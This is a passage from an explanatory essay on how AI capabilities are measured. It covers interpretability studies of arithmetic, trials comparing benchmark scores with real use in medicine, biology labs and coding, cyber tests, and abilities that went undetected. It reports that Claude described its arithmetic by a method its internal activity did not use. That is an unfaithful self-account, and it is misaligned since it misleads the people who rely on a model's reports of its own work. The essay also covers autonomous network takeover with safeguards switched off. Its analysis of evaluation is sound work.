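A single factor also doesn't show that two abilities are the same. People with a long left leg nearly always have a long right leg, so a factor analysis of leg lengths would find one factor, but someone can still break one leg and not the other. Professional work and exam questions may likewise depend on different abilities that developers have so far improved at similar rates. A company that trained a model heavily on exam questions alone could improve one ability without the other, and a buyer who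 relied on the common factor would then overestimate how well the model does professional work.

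## Evidence from inside the model

Statistical studies can't distinguish one ability from several that improve together, because they use only scores. Researchers with a copy of the model can also examine the calculations behind each answer, which is the kind of evidence needed under Borsboom's causal account of validity. Addition is a good place to start, because the answers are easy to check and several teams have studied the same few models.

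### Probes and interventions

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers (Llama3-8B has 32). In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Thousands of small units called neurons then take each list as input and add to it. After the last layer, the final token's list determines a score for every possible next token.

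A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from these lists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) recorded Llama3-8B's internal activity on problems such as "226 − 68 =" and trained a probe for each layer to predict the answer. On new problems, the probes were accurate only at the final token, and only from layer 16 onwards. This suggests that the model works out the answer about halfway through its layers.

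A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even have computed part of the answer itself. If the list contains both numbers, a flexible enough classifier could learn to subtract them, just as training meant to reveal a hidden ability can teach it instead. Researchers reduce this risk by using linear probes, which can only weight the numbers in the list and add them up.

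To find out what the model uses, researchers change part of its activity and watch the output. In patching, they replace the activity of one component with activity recorded on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that component carries information that the answer depends on. In ablation, they set a component's activity to zero or to its average value.

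*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used both probing and patching. Probes showed that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. But patching suggested that the model doesn't use this circle for the addition in questions like "What month is six months after August?" It apparently adds 6 to 8, the number for August, in the ordinary way and then converts the result to a month. When the researchers patched activity from that question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they patched activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, it answered February.

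Interventions can mislead too, especially when they don't change the model's output. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but if researchers suppress one of them, heads in later layers take over. Someone who saw only that the answer stayed the same might wrongly conclude that the suppressed head played no part in producing it.

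### How language models add small numbers

Nikankin and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J solve arithmetic problems with numbers up to 300. By patching one component at a time, they found a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for most of its performance on a task. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for the task.

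Most of these neurons seemed to follow narrow rules of thumb. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a result with a particular last digit. Each rule raises the scores of many wrong answers as well as the right one, but the right answer gets a boost from every rule that applies, so it usually ends up with the highest score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and found that 91% of the important neurons fitted at least one of their rules. They wrote the rules after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as fitting a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covered.

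*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers below 100. It concludes that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then add by rotation, as if turning the hands of several clocks.

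When adding 27 + 35, for example, 27 is at 7 on the circle of ten, and a turn of 35 places leads to 2, the last digit of the answer. On the circle of a hundred, the same turn leads from 27 to 62. The large circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but 61, 62 and 63 are close together on it, and the smaller circles help to separate them. When Feucht and colleagues removed just two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, Llama's answers became more likely to be off by one.

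At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace such calculations in larger models. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They then map which features influence which others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate of about 92. A parallel path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, these two results gave 95.

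The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in places where nobody had asked for a sum, such as tables of astronomical measurements. In one journal citation, it helped predict the year, 1995, from the volume number, 36, and when the journal began.

The teams tested their accounts with different interventions:

| Study | Model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Keep the addition circuit and set everything else to its average | 97% of the full model's result, on a measure of how highly the right answer scores |
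| Nikankin and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Remove 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem | Accuracy close to zero |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Patch in a fitted helix instead of the real activity for a number | 86% of the effect of the real activity |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Replace the inputs to the most important neurons with a fitted formula | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
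| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap "6 plus 9" for "9 plus 9" in the journal citation | The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998 |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Remove 28 neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24% |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which account is best. The 97% compares the right answer's score with the highest score, so a circuit could do well on it while often putting the right answer second. Nikankin's team, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, did its patching only on problems that the models had answered correctly, so those results mostly explain successes. There is no figure for how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain.

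The accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 can be described as following a rule of thumb or as marking a position on the circle of ten. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found fall into groups that respond at intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as the rotation account predicts. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix for the sum, and they allow that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, similarly concludes that its methods don't single out one algorithm and that rules of thumb may coexist with exact calculation in the same model.

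### Do rules of thumb count as being able to add?

One answer is that they don't, because someone who can add has a procedure that works for any two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a real algorithm, and they doubt that any heuristic would extend to all possible results. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is no help with twenty-digit numbers. GPT-J's results fit this view. It got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, with numbers below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin's, with numbers up to 300. (The prompts also differed, which probably explains part of the drop.)

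The rules also fail in a way that a procedure shouldn't. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. Some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule. For example, a neuron that detects when the first number is even might respond to most even numbers but not to 226.

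The other answer is that inexact parts can combine into an exact method. Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 was 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is always right, the method is always right. It would be odd to say that a system that gets every sum right can't add because it doesn't carry digits. People who add on paper also rely on a memorised table for single digits.

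Queloz and Beckmann offer a standard that fits this second answer, although they write about understanding rather than addition. They ask whether the relevant circuitry is sound, meaning that its states and steps match the structure of the problem closely enough to give reliable answers over a stated range. They also ask whether the model uses this circuitry when it should, and whether it then controls the output. By this standard, the number of mechanisms involved doesn't matter.

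Both answers are reasonable, and the choice between them matters less once the claim states the range of numbers it covers. Llama3.1-8B got 98% of sums below 100 right, and its mechanism is no reason to deny that it can do such sums. The mechanism is a reason to doubt that this success extends to longer numbers, since the model would need some further method to add them. All four studies used short numbers, so they don't explain the errors on long sums.

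Testers who know the mechanism can also work out where a shortcut would fail and write questions that expose it. If a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its wrong answers should often be off by exactly ten, and they should be most common where its estimates are least accurate. Testers can check both predictions without looking inside the model again.

### When answers and internal activity disagree

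When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but tracing showed the same two parallel paths as before. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process. If so, a model's account of its method is poor evidence of the method it used, and a model that explains a task badly may still be able to do it.

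A model can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B gets questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues patched the model's internal activity from questions it had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, it produced the correct total (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) 63% of the time. So for many of these questions, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month (June in this example), an error that anyone scoring only the months would have attributed to its addition.

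Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, reported a wider gap between what probes can detect and the models' own answers. Before an AI agent chooses a tool, it has to identify what kind of help a request needs. The researchers asked whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained probes on 1,600 requests labelled yes or no for each question, using the models' activity just before the models began to reply. They also gave the models the definitions and four examples, and asked them to label the requests.

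The table gives the share of requests with all three labels right. The last column covers a separate set with misleading wording. One of these requests says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists, which sounds like a request to check a live inventory.

| | Probe | Model's own labels | Probe, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
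| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.3% | 58.2% |

A control in the same study weakens the case that the models contain much more information than their answers show. The researchers also trained classifiers on the text of the requests alone, without the models' activity. The best of these got 86.0% right, which is also far better than the models' own labels. Much of the gap between the probes and those labels therefore probably comes from the training, since the classifiers learned from 1,600 examples and the models saw four. The probes' lead over the text classifiers is clearer evidence that the models' activity contains extra information. That lead was 6.5 to 8.8 percentage points on the main test, and about 20 to 24 on the misleading requests.

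Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a trained classifier with a single fixed prompt, and that the models might do better with another prompt or with training. They didn't intervene on the activity, so they can't tell whether the models use this information when choosing a tool. The study covers only four fairly small models, and language models wrote many of the requests.

### Predicting success before the model answers

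If a model's internal activity shows whether it is about to succeed, testers might be able to estimate what it can do without running every task. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict success on mathematics and programming problems from the model's activity before it wrote anything. They used the same measure as Zhou and colleagues, the chance that a success is ranked above a failure (0.5 for guessing).

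For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, this figure was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the words of the problem. When the model reasoned at length, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's figure fell to 0.64. A more flexible classifier still reached 0.76, so some of the information was present but a linear probe couldn't extract it. Early activity may matter less when the model has more chances to find and correct its mistakes.

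On competition problems that thousands of school students had attempted, probes of the models' internal activity predicted difficulty for the students better (correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). A probe that seems to detect whether a model can solve a problem may therefore be partly detecting that the problem looks hard.

Such predictions are useful even if nobody knows what information the probe uses. The researchers used them to send each problem to a suitable model, and matched the accuracy of their best single model on one benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. But the probe learns from graded answers to similar problems, so it can't replace the tests that produce those grades. It also doesn't show why the model succeeds. If a model succeeded on test questions because they had leaked, a probe could learn to predict that success just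 as well.

### Narrow results and limited access

Freiesleben noted that almost all the mechanisms researchers have traced are for narrow tasks, and none is for reasoning as a whole. The closest examples are of reasoning in single cases. When Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure to Claude and asked which other symptom to check for, its reply depended on features for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested a symptom of a different illness. This is good evidence that Claude reached that first reply through a diagnosis and not just by associating words, but Lindsey and colleagues warn against trusting models' medical answers on the basis of this result.

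A model may not have a single reasoning circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Queloz and Beckmann discuss, searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that could do a given task alone. It discouraged each search from reusing connections that earlier searches had found, and it found several circuits with little overlap. If even a simple task has several sufficient circuits, finding one doesn't show that the model normally uses it, and removing one doesn't remove the ability.

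Failing to find a mechanism for an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If we treat that as the chance of finding a mechanism that exists, a failed search would lower a 50% probability that the mechanism exists to 43%. A search can miss an existing mechanism because the substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, because the calculation is spread over too many parts, or because it doesn't match any concept the researchers thought to look for.

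Most outsiders can't use these methods on the leading commercial models, because probes and interventions require direct access to a model's internal activity. Independent researchers therefore mostly study models that anyone can download. The study of Claude came from the company that makes it. A buyer or regulator who can only send prompts and read replies has to rely on the developer's account of what happens inside the model, or on tests of its behaviour.

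## Test scores compared with results in real use

A buyer or regulator who can't look inside a model can still compare its test scores with what happens when people use it. Suppose a model gets 90% on a tax exam, but an office that uses it gets only half of its tax forms right. The exam may have measured knowledge of the rules rather than skill at filling in forms. The clerks may not know how to prompt the model well, and may leave out facts it needs. Or the office's work may involve difficulties the exam didn't have, such as missing records.

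Comparing the exam score with the office's results doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers need measurements in between, such as how well the model fills in the office's own forms when it has all the facts. If it still gets only half of them right, the exam measured the wrong thing and the clerks are not at fault.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial that took measurements of this kind. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined having a medical problem at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They listed conditions that might explain it and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant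 conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
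| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Those without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If the model users' rate was a third, the rate without a model would be about 47%.

Some of the loss happened during the conversations, where the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

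A larger loss came after a relevant condition had come up. About half of the conversations that contained one didn't lead to a right answer, even assuming that every participant who named a relevant condition had learned it from the model. The models had made the choice difficult, because they suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34.0% of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

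The scoring rule may account for part of the gap. An answer counted as right if it included at least one relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models might have led by less if the researchers had limited them to one or two conditions.

The pattern was different for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose the best one in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as participants without a model. The models' own judgement was a large part of the problem, because even a user who always followed their advice would have been wrong in more than 40% of cases.

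To find out whether ordinary tests would have predicted the results, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and asked another model for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. This is better than the real participants did but far below the models' score with the full scenario, so accuracy drops in conversation even when the patient writes fluently and has every fact available. However, the simulation is a poor substitute for people, because simulated patients and real participants named the right conditions on different scenarios.

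Exam questions and complete scenarios come with the relevant facts already selected, but in real consultations doctors have to ask for them, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues argue that a model advising patients needs a similar skill. On this view, part of the gap comes from a weakness in the models that the tests didn't measure. Users also contributed to it by withholding information or ignoring good advice. The trial used invented cases, so it doesn't show how being ill would change what people do. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or less fully out of fear.

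A claim about what people can do with a model needs evidence from people using that model. These models' scores are therefore not enough to conclude that they could help the public recognise common illnesses. It would also be wrong to conclude from the trial that the models couldn't recognise the illnesses themselves.

### Laboratory work by beginners

Models also do well on written biology tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this ability helps beginners do laboratory work themselves.

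Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

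So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't measure the effect of the models precisely. The researchers had chosen the sample size expecting success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the models could have doubled the success rate.

Other outcomes favored the group with models. A larger share of this group than of the control group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they added later, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from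 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give a very large benefit, but weak evidence that they gave no benefit.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests measured something different, because experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have failed to make full use of what the models could do. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using the models more would probably not have been enough, though using them better might have been.

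Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave wrong details on one task when participants asked for specific recommendations. The setting probably mattered too, because laboratory work requires skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Another study makes it less likely that poor prompting was the main obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on written and computer-based biology questions and found that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Beginners with access often roughly matched or outperformed the models working alone, so they could elicit much of the models' ability on these questions. The two studies differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the difficulty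 in the laboratory came from the laboratory work itself.

A regulator also can't use the trial as an upper limit on risk. Hong and colleagues warn against this because better tools or more practised users might get more from the same models. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models.

### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can compare scores on programming benchmarks with real use more directly, because the people who would use the code can review it. SWE-bench Verified takes real problems from open-source projects and checks a model's solution with automated tests. In a real project, a solution also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

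METR first compared the two standards in 2025, with one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) Most of the changes had passed the tests. The models ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

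Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The reviewers didn't know who had written each change, and they accepted 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the reviewers' inconsistency would have widened the gap to 35 points.

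The maintainers' reasons help explain the gap. They rejected some changes because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. The benchmark measured whether code works, but the maintainers also cared whether others could read and maintain it. They rejected other changes for breaking another part of the program or not solving the problem, so the automated tests had passed some code that didn't work.

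Automated tests can also miss progress. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was much smaller among only the models that were the best of their time.

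Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the work, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the style problems. Testers could pass the maintainers' comments back to the models and count how many revised changes the maintainers accept. If most are acceptable on the second attempt, a company can close much of the gap by changing how it uses the models. If the same errors remain, the models are the more likely cause.

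Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this error in 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found valid solutions to only one problem.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified had increasingly leaked into training data. Such leakage is unlikely to explain why maintainers rejected so many changes, since a model that remembered the original solution would have submitted something close to what the project had already accepted. But it could mean that models do worse on new problems than either the benchmark or the maintainers' decisions suggest.

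Even an acceptable change doesn't always save time. Another METR study found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the maintainers' decisions make that result slightly less surprising.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

In medicine and programming, results in use were worse than the test scores. In cyber security, results in use can also make a model look more capable than it is. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence.

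Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had said Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes that view partly to tests of an early checkpoint, which also caused confusion about AISI's Cooling Tower results, and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear difference between the two models.

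There was no suitable public benchmark for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI looked at results in real use. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model to secure their software. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and about 3.6 times in May. But the number of flaws found depends on effort as well as ability, and Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If organisations also searched 3.6 times as much in May, and finds rose in proportion, a model no better than its predecessors could have produced the same increase.

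Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. This evidence is limited, though, because if curl had few flaws left, even a much better tool would have found little.

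Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in code, but that its advantage over earlier models probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This matters to users because people have to check each report. Epoch AI can't say how many more flaws the model would find on a fixed budget. Running an earlier model on the same code for the same cost would measure this directly.

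The people using a model also affect how many software flaws it finds. Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reported that much depended on how well people directed the models and checked their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). A company that finds few flaws may have a weak model, sound software or too few people to follow up the model's reports.

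### A simulated network without defenders

Other security tests involve no people. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. It had stronger security than earlier networks and lacked the route that designers had planted in them for the model to find. Its design had also gone through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

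Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate under the same conditions is therefore probably above 74%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three of those conditions: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

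Because the safeguards were off, the result describes the model rather than the product customers can use. It is still the right result for a developer who needs to know what the safeguards prevent. Because nobody was defending the network, the test doesn't show how the models would cope when someone notices an attack and responds. AISI has described the same limitation in its earlier networks, which also had no penalty for setting off alerts.

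The setup error gave the models access that they were supposed to gain on their own, so the successes are weaker evidence that they could have got that far without help. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the error alone didn't make the network easy to take over. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a fairly secure network that nobody is defending, if it starts with some access and no safeguards stop it. Whether a criminal could do the same with the public version, against a company with a security team, also depends on the criminal and the company.

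Attacks in the real world are evidence about that question, but they can lag well behind what models can do, so a lack of attacks doesn't prove that models are no use to attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

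The rise isn't evidence about the strongest models either. The agency said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and that their tools gave them no new capability. Only the speed, scale and cost of the attacks changed. A model can therefore make a large practical difference without being able to do anything its users couldn't already do.

### When the models are older than the results

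These studies also lag behind new models. The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024 but was published in February 2026. METR's review included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, much as Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend for medical trials. But GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the results are mostly about the models available in June 2025.

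The effect of using a newer model depends on what caused the gap between test scores and results in real use. In the medical trial, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. A better model could still help users by asking about missing symptoms or suggesting fewer wrong conditions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

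A repeat with current models would need to measure the model alone, the conversations and the users' final answers again. If only the final answers improved, that might be because people have had two more years of practice with chatbots. The control group would also be harder to arrange, because many search engines now show AI-written answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block for participants working without a model.

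Tests without human participants are quicker to run, so AISI could publish results for GPT-6.2 Astra while it was still among the strongest models available. Evidence about what a new model can do alone will usually arrive well before evidence about what people can do with it. In the meantime, a hospital or company can run a small trial with its own staff and cases. It would learn more about its own situation from that than from a large trial of a model it no longer uses.

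## Capabilities that no test was looking for

A hospital that runs a small trial of a model learns how the model handles the hospital's own cases, but learns nothing about abilities that nobody there thought to test. Developers have the same problem, because they can score a new model only on tasks that someone has written. When no result shows that a model can do something, people tend to assume that it can't.

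### How an ability goes unnoticed

Often nobody has written a test for a capability. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) point out in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* that benchmarks take people a lot of work to create and contain only what their creators thought to include. An ability that nobody expected therefore doesn't affect any score.

In other cases a test exists, but it uses a stand-in for the real task. Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they give it a simulated one and assume that a model that fails there would also fail against a real one. That assumption doesn't hold if the stand-in demands something the real task doesn't. For instance, a test may require the model to answer from memory, when anyone using it for the real task would let it search the internet.

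An ability may also need several skills that testers have only measured separately. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) split mathematics and date problems into single steps and tested six small models on the steps and on the whole problems. They warn that separate scores can overstate what a model can do, because it may have a skill and fail to use it in context. Their results for the GSM8K word problems show that separate scores can also understate what a model can do. All six models scored between 11% and 29% when the whole task was to extract quantities from text, yet they solved 78% to 94% of the full problems, which can't be solved without reading the quantities. The steps were probably unclear out of context.

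Testing every combination of skills isn't practical. For school mathematics alone, An and colleagues sorted the GSM8K steps into 40 skills, which make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three.

### Scoring that hides gradual gains

A test can also measure the right ability and still detect nothing until models are large enough. Van Duijn and colleagues call an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. Their examples include multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks. If abilities really appear this way, tests on smaller models can't be used to predict what a larger one will do.

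In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts their argument that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose a model has the same probability of getting each step of a ten-step problem right, and earns credit only if all ten are right.

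| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of getting each step of a problem right, and a problem counts as solved only if every step is right. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, the model would score zero more than half the time. A tester who saw only the zero couldn't distinguish this model from one that can't do any of the steps.

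When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results using measures that change gradually, most of the jumps disappeared. They allowed that some jumps might be real, and there is evidence for this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which had popularised the idea, had already rescored three writing tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This evidence is only moderately strong, because some of these measures count the words a reply shares with the right answer, and a reply one step from correct may share few.

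*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a better measure, the probability that a model gave to the right option, on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. This too stayed flat before rising once the model's loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. But the exam format may explain some of the jump, because a model that hasn't yet learned to connect the letter C with the text of option C will score at chance on any measure, whatever it knows about the subject.

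*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further exceptions, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. They required the gap between the highest and lowest scores to be at least 100 times the median difference between one model size and the next. If five models of increasing size scored 0, 1, 2, 50 and 52, most people would see a jump, but the gap is only about 35 times the median difference.

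The dispute matters more for forecasting than for choosing a model to buy. A buyer who needs all ten steps right has little use for a model that gets 80% of them right, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. Accuracy per step is more useful for predicting what next year's model will do, because it may have been rising for years.

### Abilities found after the model was built

A new way of using a model can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. In chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues described in 2022, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method made existing language models much better at multi-step problems without further training. Testers who had asked the same models for only the answer had measured their scores correctly but underestimated what they could do. By 2025 the method was so common that Lu and colleagues used it with every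 model they tested.

Users sometimes find abilities too. In September 2023, some discovered that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a newly released OpenAI model, could play chess about as well as a decent club player. They gave it the record of a game in standard notation and let it continue the text. One of these users, the programmer Grant Slatton, had previously reported that GPT models couldn't play chess. He attributed their failure to the extra training that OpenAI gave its chat models.

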